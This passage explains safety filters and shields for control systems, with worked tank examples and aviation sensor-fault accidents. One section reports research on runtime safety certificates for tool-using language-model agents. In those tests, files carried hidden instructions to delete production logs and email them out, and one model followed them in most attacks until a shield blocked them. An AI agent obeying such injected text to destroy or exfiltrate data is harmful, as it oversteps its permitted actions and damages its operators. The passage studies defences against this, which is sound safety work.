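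*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadrotor that has to descend through five windy gates to a goal. One of the filters tested used fixed worst-case bounds on wind and drag. With this filter, the quadrotor hit nothing in 26 runs but never reached the goal. It climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and stayed out.

A margin works only against errors that some command can counteract. No margin protects the tank from the unmodelled pipe that brings in 6 litres of rainwater per second, because the pump cannot remove water. If the engineer includes the pipe in the calculation, each round of fixed-point iteration cuts 2 centimetres from the top of the band, and the band is empty after about 100 rounds.

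### Checking the model against recorded behaviour

Engineers can check a margin against a log of the plant's operation. For every recorded step, they take the measured level and the command, calculate all the next levels that the model allows, and check whether the measured next level is among them. If it always is, the model has *reachset conformance* with the log.

Suppose the log of the 0.8-square-metre tank contains a step in which the pump ran at 20 litres per second and the level rose from 2.00 to 2.19 metres. A model with a base of 1 square metre and demand between 4 and 8 litres per second allows only a level between 2.12 and 2.16 metres, so it doesn't fit this step. The engineer can make it fit by lowering the minimum demand to 1 litre per second or by reducing the smallest possible base to 0.84 square metres. The engineer can't tell from the log which change is right, and the two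 changes lead to different limits. At 3.0 metres, the interface permits 1 litre per second after the change to demand and 4 after the change to the base.

Both changes also fall slightly short, because the real level can still reach 3.01 metres with either new limit. Demand in that step was 4.8, not 4, so the step didn't show how fast the level can rise. A margin fitted as tightly as possible to the log covers only what has happened so far, so an engineer would normally add extra margin for conditions that haven't occurred yet.

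A wrong model can also pass the test if the log comes from a cautious controller, as in the earlier examples of the narrow tank and the weak brakes. So engineers may need to record some steps specifically for the test.

Suppose the model is right on all 1,000 independent steps that the engineer didn't use to fit it. We can then be 95 percent confident that it is wrong on at most 0.3 percent of steps. At one step every 10 seconds, that could still be 26 steps a day. Few would cause an overflow, since most would occur far from the limits. But the 0.3 percent bound holds only if future steps resemble the tested ones, and they won't if the controller pushes the level to its limit.

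### Shields for a range of probabilities

If a model includes probabilities, they can be estimated from counts in the log. If a robot slipped in 10 of 1,000 attempts at an action, the best single estimate of the probability of slipping is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. A shield that treats the estimate as exact and permits risks up to 1 percent will permit the action, even though the true risk may be nearly twice that limit.

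*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each probability with such an interval. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities within the intervals, and it keeps the total probability of ever breaking the safety rule below a limit p. It does this with a budget, which starts at p. Along with each action, the controller has to state how much of the budget it wants to have left in each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice only if

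largest possible Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where y is the current budget, v(s′) is the requested budget for s′, and the maximum is over all probabilities within the intervals. Each v(s′) also has to be at least the lowest risk that a controller can guarantee from s′.

This solves the problem that Heck and colleagues found with the coin toss and the two rooms. The robot has to make its requests before the toss. With a budget of 50 percent, it can request 100 percent for room A and nothing for room B, which averages 50 percent. It may then take the harmful action in A but not in B. If the coin might be biased, so that the probability of room A is anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the robot can request at most 83 percent for A, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. It may then choose the harmful action in A with at most that probability.

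The paper proves that this shield is *sound*, which means that every policy it allows stays within the limit p for all probabilities in the intervals. It also proves that the shield is *optimal* if the guaranteed risks are exact and the simplified model doesn't merge histories that differ in the full one. Optimal means that any policy that stays within the limit for all those probabilities can earn the same reward behind the shield. When the intervals come from data, soundness holds for the real plant at the intervals' confidence level.

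The experiments compared this robust shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact, in two versions each of a video-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. With small and moderate samples, the other shield often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it. The exception was a slippery version of Pacman, where the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the robust shields permitted more actions, and agents using them earned rewards close to those possible with the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes and three random starts, so the theorems are much stronger evidence for soundness than the measurements.

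No number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible. The paper therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum were 1 percent, about 300 trials without an outcome would rule it out at 95 percent confidence. An accident with a probability of one in a million would violate the assumption, and the data would not show it.

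### A certificate for tool-using agents

The samples for those shields came from a simulator in which any action could be tried in any state, but operators of a real system usually have only its logs. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) gives a six-step procedure that uses logs to bound the probability that a language-model agent causes irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, within a task of at most T tool calls.

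1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has write access", which together make up the state.
2. The engineer sorts the tool calls into types and adds a "halt" action that ends the task and hands over to a person.
3. For each pair of state and action, the engineer lists the possible next states and fixes a number of observations, n, before opening the logs. A program counts the outcomes of the first n.
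4. Around the observed frequencies, the program draws a set of probabilities wide enough to contain the true ones with the chosen confidence. If the logs hold fewer than n observations of a pair, the set contains every possible probability.
5. The program works backwards from the end of the task, assuming at each step the most harmful permitted action and the most harmful probabilities in the set.
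6. If the resulting risk exceeds the operator's limit, the program forbids an action and calculates again.

Fixing n in advance prevents bias. How often an agent uses a tool depends on the results of its earlier uses, and an analyst who chose n afterwards might stop counting just before the first accident.

The calculation in step 5 is

V_k(s) = largest possible Σ P(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where k is the number of remaining calls, V is 1 in harmful states and 0 after a halt, and the maximum is over permitted actions and over probabilities in the set. With confidence 1 − δ, no controller behind the interface can cause harm with a probability above V_T at the starting state. The confidence refers to the logs. With δ = 0.05, up to one set of logs in 20 may be misleading enough to produce a bound that is too low.

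This partly addresses the concern that a new controller will use commands the old one avoided. The old controller's choices affect how much data there is for each action, but they don't make a rarely used action look safe, because the procedure assigns the worst case to any action with too little data. The operator can therefore replace the language model without recalculating, provided that five assumptions hold.

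- Once the chosen facts and the type of action are known, nothing else in the agent's history affects the probabilities of the next state, and these probabilities don't change over time.
- Harm is permanent, so a harmful state always counts against the agent.
- The agent can halt safely from any state that isn't already harmful.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever controller issues the call.
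- The list of possible next states for each action is complete.

Halting is usually safe in a file system, but a tank needs a pump controller at all times, so "halt" would have to mean handing over to a fallback controller that keeps the level in its band. As with the rainwater pipe, the guarantee fails if the engineer leaves a possible outcome off the list of next states. Adding impossible outcomes only makes the bound looser.

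The assumption about history is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the logs come from an agent that deleted only temporary files, and the engineer has defined a single action type, "delete". A new agent can use the same action type to delete other files, with consequences that don't appear in the logs. Baheri and Wei therefore require the action types or the facts to record every argument that matters, such as the file's path.

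They also calculate how much a small violation of this assumption raises the bound on the risk. If the history can change the probabilities of the next state by up to η, summed over all outcomes, the bound rises by at most Tη/2, where T is the number of calls in the task. For 10 calls and η = 0.02, the increase is up to 10 percentage points, which may be more than the operator's entire risk limit.

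### The cost of a hazard that never occurred

The width of the set in step 4 comes from the formula

β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where k is now the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-action pairs, and β limits the sum of the differences between the true and observed probabilities. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, any increase for one outcome requires an equal decrease elsewhere. A single outcome can therefore gain at most β/2.

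With 3 possible outcomes, 50 pairs, 95 percent confidence and 1,000 observations, the logarithm is ln(6 × 50/0.05) = ln 6,000, or about 8.7, so β is √(0.002 × 8.7), or about 0.132. If one of the three outcomes is harmful and never occurred in the 1,000 observations, its probability under this calculation could still be up to 6.6 percent, which is half of β. After 10,000 observations the figure is 2.1 percent, because ten times the data reduces it only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

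The risk also accumulates over the task. If the agent can take this action 10 times, a risk of 6.6 percent each time adds up to about 49 percent, and a risk of 2.1 percent adds up to about 19 percent. Keeping the total below 5 percent would take about 166,000 logged observations of this one pair. With less data, the interface has to restrict the action even if the action is harmless.

The intervals in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* are much narrower for outcomes that never occurred. With the same confidence and number of outcomes, a hazard absent from 1,000 trials gets an upper limit of about 0.9 percent, and roughly 1,700 observations would be enough for the 10-call task. The limit for an unseen outcome falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for β. Much of the caution therefore comes from the choice of statistical formula, and a better one might save an operator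 years of logging.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 49-cell grid with known probabilities and a harmful block in the middle. They built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes, with a certified risk of 7.2 percent. The true risk was 0.9 percent, even for a controller that always chose the most harmful permitted action. They then repeated this with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the certified risk was never below the true risk.

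The shield forbade half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every observation instead of only the first n.

The other test used a simulated file system with a protected directory. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. The table compares five shields built from those logs, with results averaged over 200 random starts. The adversary is a controller that tries to cause harm by any permitted route.

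| Shield | Pairs forbidden | Certified risk | Adversary's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates taken as exact | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Certificate for the scripted agent only | 0% | 0, for that agent | 100% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | none | 0% |
| Bayesian intervals | 8.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei | 4.2% | 0 | 0% |

The shield computed as if the estimates were exact had a certified risk of zero, because the logs contained no accidents. The robust shield accounted for the possible danger in the missing data and blocked the few untried actions that could lead to harm. A competent agent completed 99 percent of its tasks with any of the five shields.

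The researchers then put seven controllers behind the robust shield: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models that were each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with hidden instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of episodes in which harm occurred ranged from 0 to 84.7 percent across controllers. With it, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes.

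Blocking affected each model's usefulness differently. Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instructions in 31 of the 39 attacks. The shield blocked only the 39 injected deletions, and the model completed 55.3 percent of its tasks with or without it. The middle model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the shield blocked this and prompted the model again, it went back to get confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. When run without randomness, the smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

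With no harm in 1,050 episodes, the average rate of harm for these controllers and attacks is below 0.29 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This is weaker evidence about other environments, because the researchers designed the file system and knew which facts mattered. To test their choice of facts, they checked whether the next state still depended on the previous state after accounting for the current state and action. They found no such dependence with the full set of facts, but when they removed the one recording confirmation, the test detected it in 4 of 7 pairs. A test like this can expose a missing fact but can't prove that none is missing, and it covers only pairs that occur in the logs.

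### Testing a smaller margin during operation

A plant can also start with a wide margin and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) do this for barrier functions in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. After each step, they measure how far the barrier function's actual value fell below the predicted one. For each of several smaller margins, they test whether the probability of a shortfall larger than that margin is below a chosen level, say 10 percent.

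The test works like a series of bets against the margin being too small to meet that level. It starts with a score of 1. A step on which the margin was large enough multiplies the score by 1.05, and a step on which it wasn't multiplies it by 0.55. If the true probability of a larger shortfall is exactly 10 percent, the average factor is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

so the score doesn't tend to grow, and at higher probabilities it tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A score of 20 therefore certifies the margin with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call such scores *e-values*. Their advantage here is that the controller can check them after every step and stop at any time without weakening the result. Other tests often lose their validity if someone keeps looking until the answer is favourable.

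The score reaches 20 after 62 consecutive steps without a larger shortfall, which take just over ten minutes for the tank. One larger shortfall cancels the gains from about 12 steps without one. But the test would also certify a tiny margin for the 0.8-square-metre tank after ten minutes with the inflow close to demand. The certificate shows only that the probability was below 10 percent at some time during the test.

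To use the margin later, Trakas and colleagues add a bound on how much the probability could have risen in the meantime. The bound grows as current states and commands get further from past ones, and it includes a term for changes in the disturbance. When it exceeds a preset allowance, the controller returns to a wider margin. The data make the filter less cautious, but the designer still needs enough prior knowledge of the plant to supply the constants in the bound and an initial margin that is always sufficient.

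The table shows results from a simulated maze, where the filter had to keep the probability of a larger shortfall below 30 percent at every step.

| Filter | Average margin, relative to the widest | Mission time | Violations of the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Widest margin | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% |
| E-values, general bounds | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
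| E-values, detailed bounds | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |

With general bounds on how fast the risk can rise, the method gained almost nothing over the widest margin. It saved about three seconds when the bounds accounted for the maze's geometry and the size of each margin. A limit of 30 percent per step is weak, even though violating the barrier condition doesn't always mean hitting a wall. With these settings, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100 percent just five steps after the controller could first have used a smaller margin.

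### Filters that update their own model

AL-Sunni and colleagues keep a bank of thousands of possible plant models and rank them by how well they predicted the last few steps. Their filter permits a command only if it is safe under every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. They simulated a quadrotor carrying an unknown load in wind that reversed without warning. Using the last 0.1 seconds of data, the filter brought the quadrotor safely to the goal from all 26 starting points. Three other adaptive filters succeeded from 62, 62 and 88 percent of them. In tests with a small real drone flying past an obstacle in the wind from a fan, the drone kept its distance in all eight flights with the filter, but came too close in six of eight when the filter used a fixed model.

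The proof requires that the bank contain a model that does not overstate safety, that the tolerance keep this model in use, and that some command be safe under all the models in use. The tolerance matters for the vehicle on the wet road because, before it brakes, models with strong and weak brakes predict its motion equally well, and measurement noise could make the wrong one look slightly more accurate. A filter that uses only the best model may then use the one with strong brakes, while a filter with some tolerance keeps both and leaves 20 metres. AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment and used zero in their hardware tests.

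In reinforcement learning, the shield can learn along with the controller. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a known list of possible transitions and estimate their probabilities during training. A cautious shield blocks actions for which there is little data, so the controller can't try them and collect the data that would show they are safe. To avoid this, the controller bypasses the shield and takes a random action on 5 percent of steps, so safety during training isn't guaranteed.

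The shield also had to look far enough ahead, because accurate probabilities don't help if the harm lies beyond the period it covers. In one task, the controller chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The final controller came to harm in 40.1 percent of episodes when the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, and in none when it looked at least 100 steps ahead.

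In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks to predict the plant and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Their filter avoids both failures and uncertain regions, and the permitted region grows as new data arrive. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, their method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. They note that safety carries over to the real plant only where the learned model is accurate, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

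### The first storm after a dry summer

Suppose the tank has a pipe that brings in 3 litres of rainwater per second only during storms, and all the data come from a dry summer. A model without the pipe may fit many summer steps perfectly. A certificate based on those steps would depend on the probabilities staying the same, and a test for missing facts would find nothing, because "it is raining" was false throughout. Nothing in the summer's data would make neural networks trained on it differ in their predictions about rain. A bank of models could adapt within a few steps, but only if it included a model with the pipe.

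Tests during operation don't remove the problem either. In Trakas and colleagues' design, each test ends once it has certified a margin, so larger shortfalls during the storm don't cancel the certificate. The controller widens the margin only if the designer's bound on changes in the disturbance allows for such a storm.

A fixed margin for 3 litres per second of extra inflow would keep the level within its band from the start of the rain, but the engineer would have to anticipate the pipe without any help from the data. Alternatively, the interface could use the smaller margin in dry weather and check each measurement against the model. If the storm begins with the level at 2.84 metres, the pump at full power and demand at 4 litres per second, the level reaches 3.03 metres instead of the predicted 3.00. The interface can then switch to the wider margin, which stops the pump, and the level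 returns to 3.00 metres in another 30 seconds. Without the switch, the level could stay at 3.03 metres until the rain stopped.

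## Wrong measurements, late commands and failed actuators

An interface with an exact plant model can still let the tank overflow. It calculates the permitted inflows from the gauge reading and assumes that the pump carries out each command immediately and exactly. If the reading is wrong, or the pump responds late or inexactly, the permitted inflows may be unsafe for the tank's actual level.

### Faults in the gauge, the timing and the pump

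In each case below, the plant model is exact, demand stays at 4 litres per second and the controller always requests the highest permitted inflow.

Suppose the gauge reads 5 centimetres low. When the water reaches 3.0 metres, the gauge shows 2.95 and the interface permits 9 litres per second, which raises the level to 3.05 metres. The gauge then shows 3.0, the interface permits 4 litres per second, and the level stays at 3.05. The setpoint interface has the same problem because its inner loop reads the same gauge. With a setpoint of 2.96 metres, the level also settles at 3.05.

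If the gauge freezes at 2.0 metres, the interface permits 20 litres per second at every step. Starting from a real level of 2.0 metres, the water rises 16 centimetres in each 10-second step. It reaches 2.96 metres after six steps and 3.12 after seven, and keeps rising at the same rate.

A delay can do as much harm as a faulty gauge. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, while the previous one is still running. With the level at 2.84 metres and the pump at 20 litres per second, the interface permits another 20, which would raise the level to exactly 3.0 metres if it took effect immediately. But the level has already reached 3.0 when the command takes effect, and it rises to 3.16. The interface then stops the pump, but the restart also comes too late, and the level ends up swinging between 2.96 and 3.04 metres once a minute.

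If the pump jams at 20 litres per second, the level rises as fast as with the frozen gauge, even though the interface receives the correct level reading.

### How flight envelope protection works

Airliners have had an interface of this kind for decades, with a human pilot as the controller. On an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces. *Flight envelope protection* is software in those computers that keeps the aircraft within limits on angle of attack and other quantities. A wing's *angle of attack* is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls.

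An interim report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), describes how angle-of-attack protection works on an A321. The software has two thresholds, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax. Once the protection is active, the stick's position sets an angle of attack. The computers steer towards AlphaProt when the stick is released and towards AlphaMax, the largest angle the pilot can command, when it is fully back. This is a form of rescaling, since the stick's whole backward travel covers only the permitted range.

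The protection has worked as intended in service. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* describes an Air France A321 that lost speed on its approach to Paris in 2012 without the crew noticing. The protection activated, and the incident caused no damage.

The computers provide all these protections only in *normal law*, their standard mode. After certain faults they switch to *alternate law*, which keeps some of the protections, or *direct law*, which has none.

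### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, and 12 of the injuries were serious.

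Three units supplied the aircraft's air data, including the angle of attack. Unit 1 had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The ATSB explains how the computers were meant to deal with this.

1. Normally, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either differed too much from the middle value of the three, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
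3. If a unit's value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without comparing the three values again.

Two spikes could get through if the first lasted less than a second and the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Simulations showed that this would explain the first dive. Unit 1 reported 50.6 degrees and unit 2 reported 2.3, and the computers used the average, about 26. A value above 30 degrees would have switched off the high angle-of-attack protection, but averaging brought the spike below that. The protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a second mechanism, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6.

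The computers also limited how fast the accepted value could change, which was meant to reduce the effect of spikes but here slowed the value's return to the true angle. In the simulation, the second spike lasted 0.4 seconds after the computers accepted it, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. During that time the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

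Using the middle value of the three would have removed the spike completely. The designers had avoided this because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote sensor 1. The flaw came from a redesign after a problem in test flights, according to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*. The safety assessment had included the risk that a false high angle could push the nose down, but not this way of producing one. Airbus has since changed the software so that false data from any one unit can't affect the result, ATSB (2011) reports.

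### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The BFU report gives the aircraft manufacturer's analysis. The sensors stuck at about 4.5 degrees, a normal value at the time. But AlphaProt falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and near 31,000 feet it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value.

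When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back, but the descent rate still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. To stay level, he had to keep it more than halfway back.

The computers compared the three sensors and, about a minute after the dive began, rejected the only correct one because it disagreed with the other two. The crew messaged technicians on the ground, who worked out that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive, the crew switched off one of the two air-data units receiving the false values. The computers changed to alternate law, which ended the protection, and the aircraft flew normally. Nobody was hurt. Airbus then told crews to switch off two of the three units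 in such a case, and warned that even a fully pulled stick might not stop the dive.

### Harm caused by the interface

On both flights the pilots wanted to do something safe, and the interface blocked it. The tank's interface can also block a safe command. If its gauge sticks at 3.05 metres, the interface keeps the pump off whatever the controller requests, and high demand drains the tank from 2.0 metres to below its lower limit in 130 seconds. When the interface works from the wrong state, even a perfect controller may be unable to prevent the harm.

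Frozen sensors can also leave a protection inactive when it is needed. Near Perpignan in 2008, the crew of an A320 checked its low-speed protections by deliberately slowing the aircraft towards a limit they expected the computers to enforce. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing three days earlier and had frozen at altitude. The protection didn't act, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

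These accidents are a poor reason to remove the protection. The ATSB knew of no other case of the Qantas fault in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and pilots without protection can stall an aircraft too. A better response is to limit what the interface can do. On the A330, the protection could move the elevator only so far, and below 500 feet it acted only after the angle had stayed too high for two seconds. In simulated dives from just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet before any crew response.

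### Limits tightened for a known sensor error

If the gauge is never wrong by more than e metres, the interface can allow for the highest level that fits the reading m:

u ≤ 4 + 100(3.0 − m − e).

This limit never has to fall below 4, because the real level is at most 3.0 metres if the guarantee has held so far. The interface can likewise base its minimum inflow on the lowest possible level, and this minimum never has to exceed 8. With e = 0.05, an accurate gauge and a demand of 4, the level under the controller that always asks for more now stops rising at 2.95 metres. Losing 5 centimetres at each end of the band removes 100 of its 2,000 litres.

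The tank can tolerate gauge errors of up to 98 centimetres either way, because every reading still leaves at least one permitted inflow. But at a reading of 2.0 metres, the real level could be anywhere from 1.02 to 2.98 metres, and the only inflow safe at both ends of that range is 6 litres per second. If the error could be slightly larger, that reading would leave no permitted inflow.

For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the same idea means treating the obstacle as larger than it is. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires every position consistent with the estimate to be safe. It calculates the range of possible errors by conformal prediction, a statistical method based on past errors, so the real error falls within that range only with a chosen probability. The allowance for error also has to grow when a filter plans ahead, as in *Output Feedback Backup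 Control Barrier Functions* (2026), because the real path can diverge from the estimated one.

Steering makes the problem harder because the best way round an obstacle depends on whether the robot is slightly left or right of its centre, which may be uncertain. If the filter allows only commands that are safe from every possible position, the robot may stop in front of the obstacle. Using the best estimate with an added safety term keeps the robot moving, but it may collide if the term is too small. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that such a term preserves the guarantee for small errors, and warns that setting it too high makes the commands jump in response to tiny changes in the estimate.

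Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, combine the two approaches. Their plants have a barrier condition of the form

p(x) + q(x) · u ≥ 0,

where p covers the current margin and how it changes without a command, and q covers the effect of the command u. Their DMR filter uses the lowest value of p over all possible states, but takes q only at the estimated state, so that it can commit to one direction. This leaves a gap if the command's real effect is worse than estimated. After choosing a command, the filter can therefore calculate the largest possible gap and check whether the remaining margin covers it. If it does, the command satisfies the condition in every possible state. Their second filter, NMR, replaces the search for the lowest p with a neural network. It is faster and less cautious,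 but has no guarantee.

They ran each filter 1,000 times on a simulated quadrotor. The table gives results at an error setting of 0.3, which in their simpler planar test meant errors of up to 30 centimetres in each direction.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Out of time | Time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed safety term, high setting | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
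| Self-adjusting safety term | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Safe from every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The extra safety added less than a tenth of a second per flight. In another test, a four-legged robot's estimate of the distance it had walked was up to 18 percent too low, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the standard barrier and in none of ten with NMR, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The researchers also set the filter's error bound to cover both errors, which a user can do only if their size is known.

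### Noise, smoothing and lag

Small random errors in measurement can be a problem because many filters need speeds as well as positions. Suppose an interface calculates a vehicle's speed from two positions measured a hundredth of a second apart, each accurate to within 1 centimetre. The calculated speed can be wrong by up to 2 m/s. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, its calculated stopping distance could be anything from 6.4 to 14.4 metres.

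Malik (2026) proves in *The Space-Time Transform* that noise of any fixed size, if it varies fast enough, can make filters that depend on such rates of change require more than the actuators can deliver, so that the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Engineers often smooth the measurements first, but smoothing causes lag. If the tank's interface averages the last two readings, the average is 8 centimetres too low while the tank is filling at full power, so the level can reach 3.08 metres.

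Malik's remedy is to include the smoothing in the safety condition, which can then allow for the lag. In his simulations, this kept every run safe and reduced the total movement of the command by over 99 percent compared with conventional barriers. Like any margin, the allowance for lag prevents the controller from using part of the safe set.

### Between measurements and after a delay

A barrier condition checked only at each measurement does not guarantee safety between measurements. A drone flying at 10 m/s with a check every tenth of a second travels a metre between checks, so it could hit a post half a metre wide that lies between two safe positions. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) adds a term to the barrier condition to account for the time between measurements.

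The tank has no such problem if demand stays between 4 and 8 litres per second at every moment. If only the 10-second average stays in that range, demand could be 0 for five seconds and 8 for the next five. If the level started at 3.0 metres with the permitted inflow of 4 litres per second, it would rise to 3.02 metres and return to 3.0 before the next measurement.

The necessary margin depends on how fast the plant can move and how long each command stays in force. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) estimates how much the barrier function changes during each interval between measurements, using its rate of change and how fast that rate is changing. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses a similar margin and shows that it keeps the plant safe throughout the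 interval if the filter finds a permitted command at the start. In *Power System CBFs* (2026), the amount by which a plant can leave its safe set is proportional to the length of the interval, so measuring twice as often halves the excess but takes twice as much computation per second.

To allow for a known delay, the interface has to include the commands that are already on their way. With a delay of one step, the tank's upper limit becomes

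u ≤ 8 + 100(3.0 − h) − previous command.

At 2.84 metres with the pump at 20, this permits 4 litres per second instead of 20, and the level stops at 3.0 metres, but the interface has to allow for the lowest demand over two steps instead of one. Each further step of delay adds 4 centimetres of uncertainty. With a delay of more than 49 steps, just over eight minutes, the uncertainty is wider than the band and no inflow is certain to be safe. For the vehicle, a half-second delay adds 5 metres to the stopping distance at 10 m/s and 10 metres at 20 m/s.

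The interface needs this allowance only for delays that occur after it measures the state. A language model may take a minute to choose a command and, as Gao and colleagues point out about robots, the world changes in the meantime. The guarantee can still hold if the interface controls the plant safely while it waits, then checks the command against a new measurement when the command arrives. It may fail if the interface uses the old measurement that the model was given.

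### Independent sensors

With three gauges, the interface can use the middle reading. If each working gauge is accurate to within 5 centimetres and at most one has failed, the middle reading is also accurate to within 5 centimetres, however wrong the failed gauge is. The extra gauges cost money, and the method requires failures to be independent.

If each gauge fails on one day in 10,000 and failures are independent, two of the three fail on the same day about 3 times in 100 million days. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables a second gauge, such as frost, two fail together about 3 times in a million days, or 100 times as often. The ATSB notes that when Airbus developed the A330 and A340, it considered the possibility of two units failing in the same way and judged it extremely improbable. Using different types of sensor, such as a float and a pressure gauge, makes a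 common cause less likely but means more equipment to calibrate.

The interface can also skip the vote and permit only inflows that are safe at every gauge's reading. If one gauge shows 2.0 metres and another 2.9, it permits up to 14 litres per second, which is safe if either gauge is right. But if one shows 1.0 and the other 3.0, no inflow is safe at both readings.

### Checking that commands arrive and take effect

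An interface can detect a failed actuator by measuring what it does. On the A330, each flight control computer has two channels. One commands the control surface, and the other calculates where the surface should be and compares this with its measured position. If the two positions differ for too long, another computer takes over that surface. For the tank, the interface could use a flow meter to detect the jammed pump and then close a second valve. If detection takes one step, the interface must keep 16 centimetres (8 percent of the band) free below the upper limit to absorb the extra inflow.

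The second valve only helps if the same fault can't disable it. An Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls during a 300-foot drop, according to an Airbus analysis reported in Hindustan Times' *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls during 300-foot drop* (2026). If a fault disables every actuator that could prevent the harm, choosing better commands won't help.

A fault inside the interface can also change a command. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring 22 people, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, as Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reports. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* places the fault in the computer that uses the pilot's stick movements to move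 the control surfaces. About two thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, while hundreds of others might need new hardware. A proof about the interface's program doesn't cover cases where the computer running it corrupts its data.

### Operating without a trusted measurement

If the gauge can be wrong by any amount, no margin protects the tank. The readings then carry no information about the level, so the interface could permit only inflows that are safe at every level, and no such inflow exists. The designer has to find another way to limit the error or to detect when the gauge has failed.

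The plant model can sometimes reveal the fault. With the pump at 20 litres per second, the level must rise by 12 to 16 centimetres per step. If the reading stays at 2.0 metres, the interface can detect a fault after one step. It can then set the inflow to 6 litres per second, which changes the level by at most 2 centimetres per step. Starting from at most 2.16 metres, the water stays within its limits for at least seven minutes, long enough for someone to read the level by eye.

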